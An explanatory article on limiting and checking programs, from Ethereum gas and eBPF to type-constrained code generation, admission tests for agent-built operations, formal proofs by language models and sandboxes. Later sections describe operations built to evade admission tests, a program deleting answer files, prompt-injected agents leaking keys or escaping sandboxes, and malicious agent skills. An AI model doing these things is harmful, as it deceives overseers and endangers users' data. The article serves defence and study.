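Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared record of accounts and run programs that can change it. Its instruction set allows unrestricted loops, so the network charges for every operation in units called gas. An addition costs 3 gas, and a simple payment costs 21,000. Whoever starts a transaction sets a gas limit and pays for what the program uses. An upgrade in December 2025 capped each transaction at 16,777,216 gas, enough for fewer than 5.6 million additions. The network processes transactions in blocks, and at that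 time each block could use about 60 million gas, a limit the network's operators can change.

Like other one-sided checkers, the eBPF verifier rejects some harmless programs. Ethereum accepts them, but may stop them before they finish.

### When the budget runs out halfway

Suppose a program moves 10 coins from one account to another by subtracting them from the first and then adding them to the second. If its computing budget runs out between the two steps, the coins disappear. This can happen even if the program is correct and would have finished a moment later.

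When a transaction runs out of gas, Ethereum undoes every change it has made. The sender still pays for the gas, because the network has done the work. If one program calls another and only the second runs out, Ethereum undoes just the second program's changes. The first keeps at least 1/64 of the gas it had before the call and receives a signal that the call failed. If the first program doesn't check this signal, it may record a payment that never happened.

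An eBPF program in Linux may hold a lock, which prevents other programs from changing the same data. If Linux stopped the program before it released the lock, the others could wait forever. The verifier therefore checks, before the program runs, that it releases its locks on every path.

Undoing works in Ethereum because its programs can change only the network's own records. Nobody can unsend an email, and a robot that stops in the middle of a movement may drop what it is carrying. A program can do all its calculations before taking actions like these, so that running out of steps during the calculations does no damage. If it needs to take several actions, it can record each one it completes and continue from there with a new allowance of steps. The record can be wrong, though, if the program stops between sending an email and recording that it did. Payment systems often solve this problem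 by giving each payment a unique number and ignoring any repeat, so that trying again is harmless.

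## How are programs written by language models checked and confined?

Language models mostly write in general-purpose languages such as Python, TypeScript and Rust, where a program can crash, run forever or delete files. A type checker can rule out some mistakes while the model is still writing. Testing operations before adding them to a library can keep faulty ones out, and a proof can show that a program is correct for every input. When the program runs, a sandbox limits the damage it can do.

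### Ruling out invalid code during writing

A language model writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the system uses those probabilities to pick one. In constrained generation, a checker then tests whether the text so far, including the new token, could still become a valid program. If not, the system sets that token's probability to zero and picks again.

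An ordinary compiler can't check a program while it is being written, because it judges finished programs and a half-written one is nearly always invalid. Checking only the grammar is easier but catches few errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) studied code in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Only 6 percent of the errors that stopped programs from compiling were grammatical, such as a missing bracket. The rest were mostly type errors, such as giving a number to a function that needs text.

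Their checker therefore tracks the type of everything the program has defined. Suppose the program so far ends with `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number. The function `parseInt` turns text into a whole number, so its input must be text.

| Next piece of code | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejected | the bracket is still open |
| `ber` | rejected | nothing in the program is called `number` |
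| `()` | rejected | a number is not a function, so the program can't call it |
| `, 10)` | rejected | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | accepted | this turns the number into text |

A grammar check would catch only the first mistake. The checker finds the valid option by searching for operations that convert a number to text. The model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` without the checker, but with it wrote `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

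Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, type checking removed 74.8 percent of compile errors on HumanEval and 56.0 percent on MBPP. Perfect grammar checking would have removed only 9.0 and 4.8 percent, respectively.

Correctness improved much less. In relative terms, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose by an average of 3.5 percent for new programs, 5.0 percent for translations from Python, and 37 percent for repairs of code that didn't compile. For Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest model, the share of correct new programs on HumanEval rose from 79.6 to 81.8 percent. The checker also made generation 39 to 52 percent slower.

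The checker supports only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues used it only to rewrite programs that had failed to compile without it. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, used the same checker for every program, and the benefit disappeared. In 22 of 24 comparisons, the models solved significantly more problems without the checker, and the other two showed no significant difference. At the least random setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3 percent of the HumanEval problems without the checker and 72.3 percent with it.

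The trouble came from valid code that the checker did not support. In one case, a model began to call `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined further down. TypeScript allows calls to functions defined later, but the checker does not. The model had already written `is`, so it finished the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled and gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes a similar switch from `matrix_rank`, which the constraint had ruled out, to `matrix_power`, a different operation whose name starts the same way.

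Constrained generation works better when the checker forbids only invalid output. Biagiola and colleagues showed this with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. A checker that allowed every valid file improved correctness by 2.5 percent for a large model and by up to 54 percent for a small one. When they removed features from the checker, correctness fell by as much as 97 percent.

If a type-constrained model finishes its program, the types fit together, but the program can still give a wrong answer, loop forever or delete a file. *AGDecode* (2026) extends the method to some other properties by passing conditions to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical formulas. The models in both TypeScript studies are fairly old, and stronger models tend to make fewer type errors on such exercises.

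### Admitting new operations to a library

A faulty program does more harm in a library, because later programs may build on it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, lists several ways to decide which programs to admit, including unit tests (small tests of individual functions), trial runs and another language model's judgement. These checks are often weak, and SkillsBench showed that skills a model writes for itself can be worse than none.

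*A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (Chuang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test that needs no known answers. The agent, developed at PayPal, answers questions about a merchant's sales by writing expressions in a small query language. At first, the language could summarise a whole table, for example by adding up all the payments, but it could not give a separate total for each buyer. The agent generates new questions, counts which missing abilities they need most often, and writes operations to supply them, such as `per_group_sum`, which adds up the payments for each buyer.

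The agent keeps a new operation only if it passes two main tests:

- A second implementation, written separately by the language model, must give the same results. The comparison uses records from 63 simulated merchants and awkward inputs such as empty tables.
- The results must obey a conservation law, expressed with operations that the system already trusts. For `per_group_sum`, the buyers' totals must add up to the total of all payments.

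Suppose Ann pays 5, Bob pays 3, and Ann then pays 2. The correct totals are 7 for Ann and 3 for Bob, which add up to 10. A version that keeps only each buyer's last payment gives 2 and 3, which add up to 5 and so break the conservation law. A version that credits Ann's second payment to Bob gives 5 and 5. These also add up to 10, so only the comparison with a second implementation can reveal the mistake.

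To test the rule, Chuang and colleagues made small changes to 14 operations that the agent had admitted. This gave them 138 faulty variants.

| Rule for admission | Faulty variants admitted, out of 138 | Correct operations rejected, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| It runs | 129 | 0 |
| It is reusable or makes programs shorter | 101 | – |
| It agrees with an independent second implementation | 0 | 0 |
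| It agrees with a second implementation that has the same fault | 129 | 0 |
| It obeys the conservation laws | 10 | 1 |
| Both tests, with an independent second implementation | 0 | 1 |
| Both tests, with the same fault in both implementations | 10 | 1 |

The one correct operation failed because the language model had misstated that operation's conservation law. Under the full rule, two rounds of adding operations increased the number of question types the agent could handle from 10 to 336. But the agent never gained the operation it needed most often, finding the most frequent value in a list, because no conservation law applies to it.

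Someone who knows the tests can also get around them. Chuang and colleagues designed six faulty operations to evade the tests, and four passed the full test even with an independent second implementation. One trick was to attach the right totals to the wrong buyers. Chuang and colleagues consider this harmless for now, because the language cannot look up a particular buyer's total. A later extension of the language could make the error matter.

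### Errors that two programs share

The score of 138 out of 138 depends on the second implementation not having the same fault. That is a safe assumption for small artificial changes, which are unlikely to appear in two programs by chance. But two programs can share a real mistake, because two programmers or two language models can misread the same request in the same way. If a user wants the second largest distinct number in [9, 9, 2], both implementations may return 9 instead of 2.

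Chuang and colleagues found a similar case when they compared answers from the query language with those from a separately written program for 3,000 merchants. The only systematic disagreement was about ties for the busiest day or hour. The query language returned the first of the tied periods, while the other program chose the one with the higher sales value. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and the comparison would not have revealed the ambiguity if both implementations had handled ties the same way.

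If two programs each fail 20 of 100 tests independently, they should share 20 × 20 / 100 = 4 failures on average. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from 12 models on 224 problems and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. When five programs voted on each answer, average reliability rose only from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, but their failures were still far from independent.

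In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program. They used coding agents instead of people, and 48 versions passed an initial 200 tests. They then ran these versions on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently. They traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

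Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs, and a group of three that voted on each answer failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

An admission test rejects an operation when two versions disagree, rather than settling the result by vote. An error that both versions share passes under both methods. Conservation laws can catch such errors because they test the result in another way. When both implementations had the same fault, the laws caught it in 128 of 138 cases. The laws are not fully independent either, because the same language model writes them and both implementations.

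### Proving a program correct

A proof can cover every input, including those that no test tries. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as having three parts: the implementation, the specification and the proof. Here is an implementation that finds the largest number in a list:

1. Set `best` to the first number.
2. Go through the remaining numbers in order. Whenever one is larger than `best`, set `best` to that number.
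3. Return `best`.

The specification requires that, for any list with at least one number, the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger than the result.

The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however many times the loop has run. Here, the invariant is that `best` is one of the numbers examined so far, and none of them is larger. On the list [5, 3, 7], `best` is 5, then still 5, then 7. The proof has four steps:

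1. The invariant is true at the start, when the program has examined only the first number and `best` equals it.
2. If the next number is larger than `best`, it becomes the new `best` and is larger than everything before it. Otherwise, `best` stays the same and is at least as large as the new number. The invariant remains true in both cases.
3. The loop finishes, because each pass leaves one number fewer to examine.
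4. At the end, the program has examined the whole list, so the invariant says exactly what the specification requires.

Rice's theorem shows that no checker can decide for every program whether it meets such a specification, but checking a supplied proof is much easier. In Dafny and Verus, two systems for verified programming, the author supplies the invariant and a solver tries to fill in the remaining steps. In Lean, the proof spells out every step, and a small trusted program checks each one.

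Language models have recently become very good at writing these proofs. DafnyBench tests whether they can restore missing invariants and other hints to existing programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports an original best success rate of about 68 percent. In a later test of newer models, the best single model reached about 89 percent, and the models together solved about 96 percent.

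VeriContest, a collection of competition problems in Rust published in May 2026, was much harder at first. The best model at the time, GPT-5.5, got these results when it had one attempt at each problem:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program from a description | 92.18% |
| Write the specification from a description | 48.31% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.95% |
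| Do all three from the description | 5.29% |

By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proofs for all 1,007 problems (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). They translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. For a short function that reverses a number's digits, the model found the invariant itself and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes.

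The jump from 13.95 to 100 percent is partly due to a different procedure. Opus 5.5 could test drafts in Lean and revise its proofs after errors, while GPT-5.5 had only one attempt. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also tested Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts, although it might have seen the published proofs in training. Proving short programs correct now takes little effort if the specification is good, and smaller models also proved the hardest theorems in the Lean version.

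### When the specification is wrong

Suppose the specification for finding the largest number requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, and a checker will correctly accept the proof, even though the program returns 0 instead of 7 for [5, 3, 7]. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use this example to show how a verified program can be useless. If the good specification left out the requirement that no number in the list be larger than the result, a program could satisfy it by returning the first number.

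They also measured how much verification proves about a program. They ran an existing system with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, and Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs did not specify what the result should be. For those programs, Dafny checked properties such as whether the program finishes, but not whether its answers are right in general. Only 1.9 percent had a condition tied to a separately defined specification. This is a strict count, because a condition written directly into the program can also be meaningful.

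Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every verified program to have such a condition. Even so, 11.48 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one collection of Rust problems, and 14.82 percent failed on another. A specification that didn't match the request is a likely cause, though test failures alone don't prove this. With Opus 4.7, an older model than the one that proved all the theorems, 7.79 percent of attempts at the LeetCode problems in VeriContest turned a description into a verified program that passed the tests.

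A proof also leaves out anything the specification doesn't mention, such as speed. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that verified programs for 52 of 100 competition problems of medium difficulty. Only 6 of the 52 programs passed the competition's tests, while 44 took too long and 2 used too much memory.

Specifications can be tested too. A specification is too weak if it accepts an answer known to be wrong, and too strict if it rejects a correct one. Serbanuta and colleagues tested 658 of their translated specifications on both kinds of answer. Reviews covered the rest, partly by sampling, and found none that was wrong or weaker than the original. The originals came from a benchmark of expert-reviewed specifications, and Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their method works when someone has to write a specification from scratch. Tests also can't settle what the user wants,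 such as how to treat the tie in [9, 9, 2].

### Limiting what a running program can do

A sandbox restricts what a program can access and how many computing resources it can use. These limits apply whether or not the program is correct, so they can contain a program even if all the earlier checks missed a fault.

| Limit | How it works | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
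| Files | the program can open only certain folders, and may be unable to change some of them | stealing passwords, deleting test answers | damage to files that the program is allowed to change |
| Network | the program can contact only approved addresses | sending secrets to a stranger, downloading harmful software | leaks through an approved address |
| Memory | the operating system stops the program if it uses too much | making other programs run out of memory | faults that need little memory |
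| Time | the system stops the program after a set period | endless loops | harm done before the time is up |

GenProg evolved a program that deleted the answer files, which a limit on file access would have prevented. It also produced programs that slept forever, which a time limit would stop but a step budget might not.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced both for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Without a network limit, an agent that follows an attacker's instructions could read secret keys and send them out. Anthropic points out that an agent with no file limit could change files outside the sandbox to escape and gain network access. *SoK* by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describes a real attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a large marketplace for agents and stole passwords, access keys and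 cryptocurrency wallets.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code on Linux uses a program called bubblewrap to restrict access to files and sends network traffic through a proxy, a go-between that can refuse connections. Stronger isolation is possible with gVisor, which stands between a program and the operating system's kernel, or with a full virtual machine. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that other Anthropic products use one or the other. A password is safest outside the sandbox, where the program can't read or leak it.

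But agents need some access to be useful. A coding agent has to change the project it is working on, and a sandbox that allows these changes can also allow bad ones. People can reduce this risk by giving the agent a copy of the project and reviewing its changes before accepting them.

A sandbox also has to be set up correctly. In 2026, a misconfigured test environment left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, according to the company's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. One precaution is to try opening a file and a website that should be out of reach from inside the sandbox, and to start the program only if both attempts fail.
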